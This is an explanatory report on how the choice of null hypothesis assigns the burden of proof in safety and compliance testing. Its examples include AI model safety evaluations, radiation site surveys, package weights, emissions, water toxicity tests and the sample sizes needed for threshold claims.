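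OpenAI has used similar reasoning for other models. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described that model as "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking, although the extremism score had fallen from 1.000 to 0.925. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came closer to a non-inferiority argument, because it considered how large an increase matters. OpenAI simulated the new model's use on past conversations and estimated that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. It judged the increase acceptable because the absolute rate was low, but reported no margin fixed in advance. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again dismissed a lower score, on hateful image prompts, as not statistically significant.

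There are also signs of the pattern that leads to gradual decline. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the score for sexual content involving minors falls across four successive models, from 0.924 to 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810. OpenAI counted the last step as comparable, but the total fall is 11.4 points. Some of this may be noise, and a test against the oldest model would help to settle whether the decline is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* again gives the previous production model as its baseline, this time a June update of GPT-5.5 Instant.

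Missing margins are common elsewhere in AI. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. Singh also compared the scores of compressed and original models in 1,707 public test results. In roughly 70 per cent of them, the data were not enough to establish either a difference or equivalence within 2 points.

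In 145 of those comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different items right. A new model could match its predecessor's overall safety score in the same way, while failing on prompts that the old one handled safely. A developer that wants to rule this out needs a separate limit on new failures, because a non-inferiority test on the overall score allows improvements on other prompts to offset them.

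## Who must prove what, and how does the null hypothesis decide it?

The choice of null hypothesis assigns the burden of proof, because anyone who wants to reject it needs strong evidence. When a result is inconclusive, like the 6 failures in 200 trials, the system fails if the null hypothesis is non-compliance and passes if it is compliance.

### Two presumptions about a contaminated site

A company that has handled radioactive material in a building usually has to show that the remaining radioactivity is below a release limit before others can use the building freely. The standard US guide for this is the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026). Four federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its second revision in July 2026. Surveyors divide a site into units, measure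 the radioactivity in each, and test the results against the limit.

The manual describes two ways to set up the test. Under Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the unit exceeds the limit, so the unit fails unless the measurements give significant evidence that it meets the limit. Under Scenario B, the null hypothesis is that the unit meets the limit, so the unit passes unless the measurements give significant evidence that it exceeds it.

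| | Scenario A: presume that the site exceeds the limit | Scenario B: presume that the site meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the null hypothesis means | releasing the site | refusing to release it |
| Type I error, with probability α | releasing a contaminated site (false pass) | refusing to release a clean site (false fail) |
| Type II error, with probability β | refusing to release a clean site (false fail) | releasing a contaminated site (false pass) |
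| Too few measurements lead to | more false fails | more false passes |

A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. These names depend on the null hypothesis, not on the consequences, so the practical meanings of the two errors swap between Scenario A and Scenario B. A rule that only caps α at 5 per cent protects the public under Scenario A and the site's operator under Scenario B. Lowering α to 1 per cent without taking more measurements would make Scenario A safer for the public and Scenario B more dangerous.

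### The gray region

No affordable survey can reliably distinguish a site just below the limit from one just above it. Planners therefore mark out a gray region, a range of true values next to the limit where they will tolerate frequent errors. *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (QA/G-4; EPA, 2006) gives an example in which the average concentration of a contaminant must not exceed 100 parts per million (ppm). If the planners presume compliance, the gray region runs from 100 to 120 ppm, because they judge that missing a site at 120 would endanger health. If they presume non-compliance, it runs from 80 to 100. Either way, they accept a 10 per cent chance of error at each end of the region.

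If individual readings have a standard deviation of 40 ppm, about 27 samples give these error rates. The site then passes with a measured average of at most 90 ppm under a presumption of non-compliance, or at most 110 ppm under a presumption of compliance.

| True average (ppm) | Chance of passing if surveyors presume non-compliance | Chance of passing if surveyors presume compliance |
|---|---|---|
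| 80 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 90 | 51% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 110 | 0.5% | 49% |
| 120 | under 0.1% | 9% |

The choice of presumption thus determines which side of the limit the zone of doubt is on. If the zone lies below the limit, operators of clean sites have to do extra cleaning or sampling because of the uncertainty. If it lies above, the neighbours face a health risk. Planners can shrink the zone, but halving its width to 10 ppm would take about four times as many samples.

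### Which error is worse?

EPA's main rule is to choose the null hypothesis so that wrongly rejecting it is the more serious mistake. People usually fix α, the probability of that mistake, at a low value in advance, but often let β depend on how many samples they can afford. The worse error should therefore be the one whose probability is capped. For a contaminated site, EPA compares the harm to health from leaving contamination in place with the cost of an unnecessary clean-up, which may also divert money from more urgent problems. MARSSIM gives priority to health and describes the resulting approach as "guilty until proven innocent".

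The rule has exceptions. A regulation may prescribe the null hypothesis. Under the US rules for monitoring groundwater at hazardous-waste facilities, for example, the null hypothesis is that concentrations are within background levels. Planners may also presume a violation if what they already know gives them good reason to expect one.

How heavy the burden should be is a separate question that depends on the error rates. EPA suggests starting at 1 per cent for both errors and documenting the reasons for anything looser. Its guidance for screening soil at Superfund sites (the most polluted US sites) instead starts at 5 per cent for wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis and 20 per cent for wrongly keeping it. MARSSIM also considers how fast the harm grows beyond the limit, which people often overlook. Radiation protection assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, so a site that delivers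 a dose of 16.5 against a limit of 15 carries only 10 per cent more risk than one at the limit. A fairly high error rate at the limit may then be acceptable if it falls quickly at higher doses. It would be much less acceptable for a hazard that becomes severe just above the limit.

### Who gains from poor data?

In site surveys too, presuming compliance creates an incentive to test too little, and presuming non-compliance reverses it. Suppose the surveyors in the 100 ppm example take 7 samples instead of 27. If they presume non-compliance, the chance that a site at 80 ppm passes falls from 91 to 52 per cent. If they presume compliance, the chance that a site at 120 ppm passes rises from 9 to 48 per cent. MARSSIM therefore advises regulators to watch the design and conduct of Scenario B surveys closely.

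A survey can also be weak by accident, for example if readings vary more than expected or some samples are unusable. The manual therefore requires a retrospective power analysis under Scenario B. The analyst keeps the contamination level that the planners wanted to detect, but replaces their assumptions with the actual number of usable samples and the observed variation. If the standard deviation in the example were 80 ppm instead of 40, the chance of catching a site at 120 ppm would be 51 per cent instead of the planned 91, so a pass would be weak evidence that contamination was below that level.

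The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022), which examined a draft, supported this requirement. It also asked the drafters to retract the idea that Scenario B shifts the burden of proof to the regulator. The board held that the burden stays with the manual's user, who must show through the power analysis that the data strongly support the presumption.

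The arithmetic largely supports the board. In the 27-sample survey, the highest average that passes under Scenario B is 110 ppm, and its one-sided 90 per cent upper bound is just under 120. Any site that passes has therefore shown, with 90 per cent confidence, that it is below 120 ppm. Scenario A would require the same proof if the limit were 120 instead of 100. Scenario B with an adequate power requirement therefore amounts to presuming non-compliance, but with a higher limit. Without that requirement, the effective limit has no cap and can rise as the survey becomes less precise.

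### Can anyone show compliance at all?

Some release criteria allow no added radioactivity. No site could meet such a criterion under Scenario A, because a finite set of measurements always leaves an upper bound above zero. Similarly, if a system never fails in a million trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3 per million.

MARSSIM considers Scenario B appropriate for this situation. The planners choose a discrimination limit, a level above zero that the survey must be able to detect. The site passes if the survey finds no significant excess. The Science Advisory Board agreed that the manual should recommend Scenario B only where Scenario A is infeasible, but wanted it to drop language suggesting Scenario B was less desirable.

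The board also warned that exchanging the hypotheses does not alone make the survey affordable. If the discrimination limit is very close to zero, the survey needs as many samples as before. Someone still has to decide how much undetected contamination is tolerable, even if setting the limit at zero makes that decision harder to see.

Drafters can also make a presumption of compliance too lenient. Natural radioactivity varies from place to place, so the draft manual proposed allowing sites to exceed background by three standard deviations of the variation between clean reference areas. The board called this overly permissive, since a site would have little chance of failing, and suggested 1.3 standard deviations. If background levels follow a normal distribution, about 1 clean area in 10 is more than 1.3 standard deviations above the average, but only about 1 in 700 is more than three above.

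### Making it unprofitable to try

A strict test also affects who applies. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) treats the test as a deterrent to applicants who know their product is bad but hope for a lucky result.

The usual justification for a 5 per cent level is weak. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, shows that if a regulator wants to minimise the worst expected loss, a 5 per cent level makes sense when any false approval is 19 times as bad as any false refusal. If the loss instead grows with the size of the mistake, the ratio has to be 102, and few regulators would defend either figure.

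The deterrence argument replaces them with money. Let *c* be the cost of the test, *b* the value of approval to the applicant, and α the significance level under a presumption of non-compliance. A non-compliant product passes with a probability of at most α, so its maker's expected profit from trying is at most

$$\alpha b - c$$

The expected gain is negative whenever α is less than *c*/*b*. Suppose that a test costs 10 million and approval is worth 1 billion, so the ratio is 1 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent level, a company whose product falls just short of the threshold would expect to gain 40 million from each attempt. At 0.5 per cent it would expect to lose 5 million. Repeating the test at that level would not help, because the company would spend 2 billion on average for each approval worth 1 billion.

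Most real applicants are unsure whether their product complies. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, show that an applicant's willingness to pay for a test is evidence that its product complies. In the example, an applicant that does not expect to lose money must believe that it has at least a 1 per cent chance of approval. If the significance level is 0.25 per cent, the chance that its product is non-compliant and passes by luck is at most 0.25 per cent. At most a quarter of approvals are then false, whatever the regulator believes about the applicants. The applicants' own beliefs need not be correct, because the same limit holds for the expected numbers of true and false approvals as long as applicants as a group do not lose money.

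| Significance level | Expected profit for a product just short of the threshold | Largest possible share of approvals that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +40 million | no limit |
| 1% | 0 | no limit |
| 0.5% | −5 million | 50% |
| 0.25% | −7.5 million | 25% |

For medicines, this reasoning gives levels that vary widely with the drug. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) calculates a deterrent level of 14.9 per cent for an average drug's final-stage trials, based on trial costs of $119 million and profits of $802 million. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the level is 2.7 per cent. Bates and colleagues assume that trials cost $50 million and that approval requires two successful trials, which gives an ineffective drug a 0.0625 per cent chance of approval. For drugs worth $1 billion, at most 1.25 per cent of approvals are then false. For a drug worth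 $100 billion, however, a company would expect to gain about $13 million by testing a drug it knew to be ineffective. They conclude that the US standard is too strict for typical drugs and too lenient for the most lucrative ones.

These figures are rough, and the model leaves out much that deters bad applications. It assumes that a company keeps the full reward from a false approval, but in practice lawsuits, insurers and a damaged reputation would reduce that reward. A regulator that is confident that most applicants are good can also be more lenient. Tetenov shows that it would tolerate some applications for slightly harmful products in return for approving more of the good ones.

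A more serious difficulty is that deterrence works only if the test is expensive. If a software developer could run the test for 10,000, with approval still worth 1 billion, the significance level would have to be below 0.001 per cent. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) similarly argues that a good threshold discourages selective reporting only to the extent that data are costly to collect. When tests are cheap, a regulator could charge applicants a fee or penalise false claims. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) instead proposes a contract that caps the applicant's reward according to the strength of its evidence.

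Under a presumption of compliance, deterring violators depends on the test's power rather than its significance level. A system with a 10 per cent failure rate still has a 14 per cent chance of passing the 200-trial test, so with the same costs and rewards its developer would expect to gain 130 million by applying.

### Burdens of proof in court

Statisticians borrowed the phrase "burden of proof" from the law, where it covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party that bears it loses if the court remains in doubt. The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be. Most civil cases require a claim to be more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence"), while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

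The null hypothesis works like a burden of persuasion because it determines who loses when doubt remains. A minimum sample size or power requirement is closer to a burden of production. The significance level is not a standard of proof, but EPA's guidance blurs the two. QA/G-4 describes the evidence needed to reject a null hypothesis as "beyond a reasonable doubt". A companion guide that MARSSIM quotes compares the same kind of test to a civil trial decided by a preponderance of evidence, then defends it with the criminal-law principle that it is better to free the guilty than to convict the innocent.

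A standard of proof concerns how probable a claim is given all the evidence, whereas a significance level concerns how often the test would reject a true null hypothesis. The legal scholar David Kaye stressed this distinction in the 1980s when he argued against proposals to express a court's standard of proof as a confidence level.

The two can diverge in either direction. Suppose 1,000 developers take the strict 200-trial test, and 900 of their systems are marginally over the 5 per cent limit while the other 100 have a failure rate of 3 per cent. About 24 of the non-compliant systems and 28 of the compliant ones will pass. A system that passes at the 5 per cent level is then only slightly more likely than not to comply, which barely meets the civil standard and falls well short of the criminal one.

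Conversely, 6 failures in 200 trials do not show compliance at the 5 per cent level. Yet someone who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would put the probability of compliance at 88 per cent, which exceeds the civil standard of proof. A court can also weigh evidence that the test leaves out, such as the developer's track record or the reason for each failure.

### The case for presuming compliance

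The burden of proof falls on products that meet the threshold as well as those that don't. MARSSIM acknowledges that many sites slightly below the release limit may fail under Scenario A unless the operator takes a large number of measurements. Large companies can pay for the extra measurements, but small ones may not be able to.

When a penalty follows, the objection to making developers prove compliance is that it is unfair. If an agency fined every developer whose system did not pass the strict 200-trial test, it would punish the maker of a compliant system with a 3 per cent failure rate nearly three times out of four. If it presumed compliance instead, it would punish that developer in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

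Repeated monitoring strengthens the objection. Suppose a facility has 20 clean monitoring wells, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of compliance, and the results are independent. If the facility had to prove every well clean, it would succeed in only 12 per cent of inspections. Presuming compliance reduces the problem, but an inspector who tests each well for a violation at the 5 per cent level still has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. EPA advises planners who face many such decisions to consider controlling the chance of making any error, which requires a stricter significance level for each well.

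Delay matters most when people urgently need the product. According to FEE, a free-market advocacy group, a decision analysis of clinical trials found that the best significance level for trials involving desperately ill patients was 27.9 per cent, because trying an ineffective drug harms them much less than missing an effective one. For prostate cancer the best level was 1.2 per cent, stricter than the usual 2.5 per cent. FEE argues that caution does even more harm than the analysis suggests, because the analysis treats the supply of new drugs as fixed even though larger trials cost more. Delay is also an issue in the dispute over what developers of frontier AI models should have to prove.

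But the arguments from cost and delay mostly support a lighter burden of proof, not a reversed one. Even at a significance level of 27.9 per cent, the company has to show that its drug works. In the 27-sample survey with a presumption of non-compliance, the pass mark is 90 ppm at a significance level of 10 per cent. Raising the level to 50 per cent would move the mark to 100 ppm, which amounts to using the point estimate. The mark would reach 110 ppm, the same as under the presumption of compliance, only at 90 per cent. A regulator that worries about refusing clean sites can therefore raise the significance level to set any mark between 90 and 110 ppm.

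## Which side do existing regulations favour when a result is too close to call?

Most existing regulations favour the company when an inspector is looking for a violation, and go against it when it has to show that something is safe but the result is uncertain. A batch of rice that averages slightly less than its labelled weight can therefore pass inspection, but clean-up of a polluted aquifer may have to continue even though its contamination averages slightly below the limit. Several air and water rules do not follow this pattern.

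### Packaged goods

US inspectors use NIST's *Handbook 133* (2026) to check packages. The packages in a lot must on average contain at least the labelled quantity, and the test starts from the presumption that they do. The inspector weighs a random sample, and the lot fails only if the average shortage is larger than the sample's standard deviation multiplied by a correction factor that depends on the sample size.

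Suppose an inspector weighs 24 bags from a lot of 2,000 labelled 500 g, and the weights have a standard deviation of 6 g. The correction factor is 0.422, which allows an average shortage of 2.5 g, so an average of 498 g passes. With 48 bags the factor would be 0.291, the allowance would shrink to 1.7 g, and the same average would fail.

These factors come from a two-sided 95 per cent interval, and the lot passes whenever the interval reaches the labelled weight. NIST says an acceptable lot has a 95 per cent chance of passing. On the test of the average, the chance is at least 97.5 per cent, because only one end of the interval can cause a failure. The handbook's justification is that the adjustment makes the criteria statistically valid and legally defensible.

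At meat and poultry plants under federal inspection, however, inspectors use the point estimate. A lot fails if its sample average is at all below the labelled weight, so a lot whose true average equals that weight has only about an even chance of passing.

OIML's *Quantity of product in prepackages* (2016), a model regulation for national authorities, also presumes compliance but limits both kinds of error. A lot that meets its label must have no more than a 0.5 per cent chance of failing the test of the average. A lot that is short by more than 0.74 standard deviations must have at least a 90 per cent chance of failing. For a lot of 2,000, the inspector must weigh 98 packages. The table compares the two tests for the bags in the example.

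| Test of the average | Packages weighed | Largest average shortage that passes | Chance that a lot averaging exactly 500 g fails | Chance that a lot truly 2 g short passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, standard plan | 24 | 2.5 g | 2.5% | 65% |
| OIML | 98 | 1.6 g | 0.5% | 23% |

OIML's test is kinder to honest packers and also catches more short lots, because it uses four times as many packages.

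Both systems also limit how short individual packages can be, so that a packer can't offset very short packages with overfilled ones. For a 500 g package, OIML sets a tolerable deficiency of 15 g. At most 5 of the 98 packages may be short by more than that, and a single package short by more than 30 g fails the lot. Under NIST's handbook, a single short package also fails the lot if the product is a pesticide whose label gives a minimum quantity instead of an average.

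Flour and some meat and poultry can lose moisture after packing, so the handbook gives them a "gray area" in which the inspector makes no decision and must collect more information, such as the packer's own weight checks from the plant. For a 907 g bag of flour, the gray area covers average shortages of up to 27 g. The handbook says that the gray area is not a tolerance, and a packer that shipped the lot underweight can still face enforcement.

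### Subtracting the uncertainty from emissions and food samples

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large combustion plants and waste incinerators to monitor their main pollutants continuously. The operator subtracts the value of a 95 per cent confidence interval from the results before comparing them with the limit. The directive caps this deduction at a percentage of the limit, ranging from 10 per cent for carbon monoxide to 40 per cent for hydrogen chloride.

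The directive's daily limit for hydrogen chloride from a waste incinerator is 10 mg per cubic metre, so the operator can deduct up to 4 mg. A plant with a steady reading of 13 mg then reports 9 mg and complies. The usual justification is the same as for the margin police allow before issuing a speeding fine.

The deduction is generous, because the interval is for a single measurement but the daily limit applies to an average of up to 48 half-hourly values. If the errors were independent, averaging 48 values would shrink an interval of 4 mg to about 0.6 mg. Averaging does not reduce the error of a badly calibrated instrument that always errs in the same direction, which is the best argument for the full deduction. Under a 2024 amendment, the deduction may not exceed the uncertainty of the measuring method, so an operator with a precise instrument can no longer deduct the full percentage.

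EU rules for food contaminants give sellers similar protection. Under a 2007 regulation on testing for lead, cadmium and some other contaminants, the authorities reject a lot only if it exceeds the maximum level "beyond reasonable doubt", taking measurement uncertainty into account. Cereals may contain at most 0.20 mg of lead per kilogram. If the expanded uncertainty is 0.04 mg, a lot that measures 0.23 mg passes, because the true value could be 0.19 mg, but one that measures 0.25 mg fails. A lot whose true level is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5 per cent chance of rejection.

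The protection is much greater for pesticide residues, where EU laboratories use a default expanded uncertainty of 50 per cent of the measured value. The authorities therefore treat a residue as a violation only if it measures more than twice the limit. When the residue could also cause acute harm, EU guidance allows them to lighten the burden of proof by using a lower level of confidence.

### Sewage works, drinking water and groundwater

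Water-quality standards often allow a pollutant to exceed a given concentration up to 5 per cent of the time. In *Confidence of compliance*, a 2001 paper on such standards, Graham McBride and Julian Ellis distinguish "benefit of the doubt" rules, which protect the discharger or supplier, from "fail-safe" rules, which protect the public.

The EU's 1991 directive on urban waste water gives sewage works the benefit of the doubt. Its table of how many samples may fail in a year matches a test that presumes a failure rate of 5 per cent unless there is significant evidence of a higher one. With 200 samples, the table allows 15 failures, the same number as the benefit-of-the-doubt rule allowed in the running example.

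Few treatment works take that many samples. A large one must take at least 24 a year, and 3 of those 24 may fail. If its true failure rate is 10 per cent, twice the target, it has a 79 per cent chance of passing, and even at 20 per cent it has a 26 per cent chance. The directive does limit how bad a failing sample may be. For organic pollution, a failing sample normally may not exceed double the permitted concentration.

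New Zealand's drinking-water standards of 2005 apply a fail-safe rule to the same kind of 5 per cent limit. A supplier needs at least 38 samples with none over the permitted concentration, or 77 with at most one over. These numbers rest on a Bayesian calculation of the kind McBride and Ellis proposed, which needs fewer samples than an exact test. With 38 samples, a supply that exceeds the concentration 10 per cent of the time has only a 2 per cent chance of passing, but one that exceeds it 1 per cent of the time, well within the limit, still fails about one time in three. These false fails are easier to justify for drinking water, which reaches people directly, than for sewage effluent diluted in a river.

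US groundwater rules change the presumption according to what the regulator already knows. EPA's 2009 guidance on groundwater statistics covers hazardous-waste sites, where the operator monitors wells for leaks. A well is shown to exceed a fixed standard only if the lower confidence bound is above that standard. Once contamination has led to a clean-up, the null hypothesis reverses, and the operator can show that the clean-up has worked only if the upper bound is below the standard.

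Suppose the standard is 10 micrograms per litre and the confidence interval runs from 7 to 12. That result would not be enough to start a clean-up or to end one. It is reasonable to reverse the burden of proof once a clean-up has begun, because the earlier finding that the well exceeded the limit is evidence that it may still do so.

### The Test of Significant Toxicity

The most contested reversal concerns wastewater. Chemical limits can miss harmful mixtures, so US discharge permits often require a test on living organisms. A laboratory keeps some water fleas, young fish or other organisms in diluted effluent and others in clean control water, then compares the two groups' survival, growth or reproduction.

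Under the traditional hypothesis test, the null hypothesis is that the effluent does no harm. The chance of wrongly calling a harmless effluent toxic is at most 5 per cent, but nothing limits the chance of missing a toxic one. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) describes two resulting problems. If the organisms' responses vary widely, the test can miss serious harm, and if they vary very little, it can fail an effluent for an effect too small to matter biologically.

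EPA's alternative, the Test of Significant Toxicity (TST), borrows its method from the bioequivalence testing of generic drugs. Its null hypothesis is that the effluent is unacceptably toxic:

$$\mu_{\text{effluent}} \le b\,\mu_{\text{control}}$$

Each μ is the true average response, such as the number of young per water flea. For chronic tests, which measure growth or reproduction as well as survival, *b* is 0.75, so a reduction of 25 per cent or more is unacceptable. For acute tests, which measure survival over a short period, *b* is 0.80.

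Suppose a laboratory uses 10 water fleas in each group, and the control group averages 20 young. The table compares the TST, at its recommended error rate for this species, with an ordinary one-sided test for a difference at the 5 per cent level.

| Average young in effluent | Standard deviation in each group | Traditional test | TST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (10% fewer) | 2 | toxic | not toxic |
| 18 (10% fewer) | 10 | not toxic | toxic |
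| 14 (30% fewer) | 8 | not toxic | toxic |

The first and third rows show the two problems that EPA wanted to solve. The second shows what worries dischargers, which is that an effluent with a small measured effect can fail because the data are noisy. Moore and Moore (2013) object that the TST raises the risk of false failures when test organisms vary a lot. EPA answers that the discharger can pay for more replicates. In this example, 13 water fleas per group would be enough to pass if the averages and spread stayed the same.

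The burden of proof is lighter than "presumed toxic" suggests. At the 25 per cent threshold, the accepted chance of a false pass is 20 per cent for water fleas and 25 per cent for fathead minnows. It is 5 per cent only for some methods, such as sea-urchin fertilisation. EPA also wanted an effluent with a true effect of 10 per cent to fail no more than 5 per cent of the time. It chose the error rates using more than 2,000 real tests and a million simulations.

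### The TST in court

California's State Water Resources Control Board adopted the TST in its *State Policy for Water Quality Control* (2020), and sanitation agencies challenged it. They had already gone to the federal Ninth Circuit over EPA's role in permits that used the TST, but the court dismissed their case in 2021 for lack of jurisdiction. In December 2024 a California appeal court rejected a related challenge in an unpublished opinion.

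A different panel of the California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in August 2025, holding in *Camarillo Sanitary District v. State Water Resources Control Board* that the state could not use the TST to judge compliance with federal discharge permits. The court reasoned that toxicity has no meaning apart from the method that measures it. The TST produces neither of the two measures that federal regulations approve for chronic toxicity: the highest concentration with no observed effect, and the concentration that reduces the response by 25 per cent.

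The state argued that it had changed only how laboratories analyse the data. The court replied that the 25 per cent threshold was a policy choice, and that the state's reasoning would equally have allowed a threshold of 99 per cent. It also cited EPA's own comparison of the two tests on effluents with a measured effect of 10 to 15 per cent, in which the traditional test declared 98 per cent of the effluents toxic and the TST declared none toxic.

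That comparison complicates the dischargers' case, because the method they objected to treats small effects more leniently. The California Court of Appeal accepted that the TST was probably better at identifying toxicity and fairer to dischargers, but held that this did not make it an approved method. The court otherwise upheld the board's adoption of the policy under state law.

The court objects mainly to the new threshold, but it is hard to separate from the reversed presumption. If any harm counted as toxic, no discharger could ever prove its effluent harmless, just as no finite survey can prove that a site has no added radioactivity. A regulator that wants dischargers to prove their case must first say how much harm is acceptable.

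The ruling is not final, because the Supreme Court of California has agreed to hear the case (*Summary of Cases Accepted and Related Actions*, 2025). *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025), a page on the appeal by the law firm GMSR, lists two issues, which are whether the TST violates the federal regulations and whether courts should defer to the agencies' reading of them. The case was still on the court's list of pending civil issues in July 2026 (Supreme Court of California, 2026).

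### Rules that depend on who is asserting

Some rules count measurement uncertainty against whichever party is trying to prove something. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts, a supplier that wants to prove conformity must measure a value inside the limit by at least a margin called a guard band, while a customer that wants to prove non-conformity must measure a value outside the limit by at least a guard band. The 2017 edition's default is 95 per cent confidence, which usually means a guard band of about 1.65 standard uncertainties.

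Suppose a shaft may be at most 20.050 mm thick and the standard uncertainty is 0.003 mm. The supplier can prove conformity up to a reading of 20.045 mm, and the customer can prove non-conformity from 20.055 mm. Between those values, neither can prove its case. A dealer who buys a shaft that measures 20.050 mm can't use that measurement to return it as defective or to certify it to the next buyer. The dealer's best protection is to demand the manufacturer's proof of conformity.

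The parties can agree on a different rule. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call the choice a business decision, because the costs of accepting bad parts and rejecting good ones differ from product to product. A default still matters when a contract doesn't mention uncertainty.

EU energy label rules give inspectors a tolerance that manufacturers may not use. The tolerance for a refrigerator's energy use is 10 per cent, so if the label declares 200 kWh a year, inspectors can pass a unit that uses up to 220 kWh. If the first unit uses more, they normally test three more and compare their average with the same 220 kWh limit. A manufacturer whose own tests give 215 kWh may not declare 200, because the tolerance is meant to cover differences between measurements, and using it to improve the declared figure would mislead buyers.

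Inspectors can't enforce this ban by testing alone. If a refrigerator truly uses 215 kWh and the label says 200, an accurate test will usually find it within the tolerance. The rules therefore also require the label to be no more favourable than the manufacturer's technical documentation, which inspectors can check. This catches a manufacturer that recorded 215 and declared 200, but not one that falsified its records.

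### The pattern and its exceptions

| Rule | What must hold | Presumption | Outcome when the interval contains the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged goods (NIST standard plan, OIML) | average at least the labelled quantity | compliance | passes the test of the average |
| Meat and poultry at inspected US plants | average at least the labelled quantity | neither | the point estimate decides |
| EU industrial emissions | emissions at or below the limit | compliance | complies |
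| EU food contaminants | content at or below the maximum level | compliance | authorities accept the lot |
| EU urban waste water | at most about 5% of samples fail | compliance | complies |
| New Zealand drinking water (2005) | over the permitted concentration at most 5% of the time | non-compliance | compliance not shown |
| US groundwater, before a clean-up | concentration at or below the standard | compliance | no violation shown |
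| US groundwater, during a clean-up | concentration below the standard | non-compliance | clean-up continues |
| TST, chronic tests | effect below 25% | non-compliance | effluent counts as toxic |
| ISO 14253-1 | dimension within specification | against whoever gives the proof | neither side can prove its case |
| EU energy labels, inspection | consumption no higher than declared | compliance, with a fixed tolerance | usually passes |

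Which side a regulation favours mostly depends on what the test is for. Inspectors of packages, food and refrigerators presume compliance because their finding can lead to a penalty or a product's withdrawal. The burden of proof falls on an operator that wants to end a clean-up, the owner of a radioactive site who wants to release it and, in many cases, the maker of a new medical device. ISO 14253-1 makes this a general principle.

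Operators covered by EU emissions rules run the instruments and report the results, so by ISO's logic the uncertainty should count against them, but the directive lets them subtract it from their measurements. Sewage works, which may collect their own samples, get similar treatment. In both cases, who does the measuring seems to matter less than the consequences of finding a violation, which can include fines or expensive new equipment.

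The Test of Significant Toxicity (TST) is an exception because it counts close results against the discharger, who can violate a permit without anyone having shown that the effluent is toxic. EPA introduced the TST mainly because imprecise data made a discharger more likely to pass the old test.

Although the TST presumes toxicity, it was more lenient towards small effects than the other test in EPA's comparison.

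## How many tests does a threshold claim need?

Showing that a system fails at most 5 per cent of the time takes at least 59 trials at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 1 per cent takes at least 299, and a limit of one failure in a billion takes about three billion. These minimums apply only if the system never fails during the test. A system that meets the limit but occasionally fails needs many more trials to have a good chance of passing.

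### The zero-failure rule

The minimum comes from the strictest possible pass mark, which allows no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A system exactly at the limit should manage this at most 5 per cent of the time, so

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

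The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For a limit of 5 per cent the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

Rearranged, the formula puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 5 per cent.

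The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure limit. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes three billion runs without a failure. At one run per second, that would take 95 years. Estimates of how far automated vehicles would have to drive to be shown safe are based on the same arithmetic.

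### Allowing a few failures

The 59-trial plan requires little testing, but many compliant systems would fail it. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system would need a true failure rate of no more than about 1 in 1,150.

An assessor can be fairer to such systems by running more trials and allowing some failures. Every plan in this table has at most a 5 per cent risk of a false pass.

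| Failures allowed | Trials for a 5% limit | Trials for a 1% limit | Chance of passing the 5% plan if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing the 5% plan if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 96% | 70% |

Nuclear engineers use the same trial numbers when they simulate reactor accidents. They run the simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the worst result, such as the highest temperature. They can be 95 per cent confident that this result is above the 95th percentile of all possible results, because the chance that all 59 results fall below that percentile is under 5 per cent. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) reports that the US nuclear regulator has accepted many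 methods based on this reasoning.

Hallee also measured how pessimistic the method is. On normally distributed results, the worst of 59 runs overestimated the true 95th percentile by 41 per cent on average. The fourth-worst of 153 runs overestimated it by 21 per cent, and Hallee recommended 153 runs for a test reactor in Idaho. The extra runs make a safe design less likely to look unsafe, though they don't make the finding more reliable.

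### Planning for both errors

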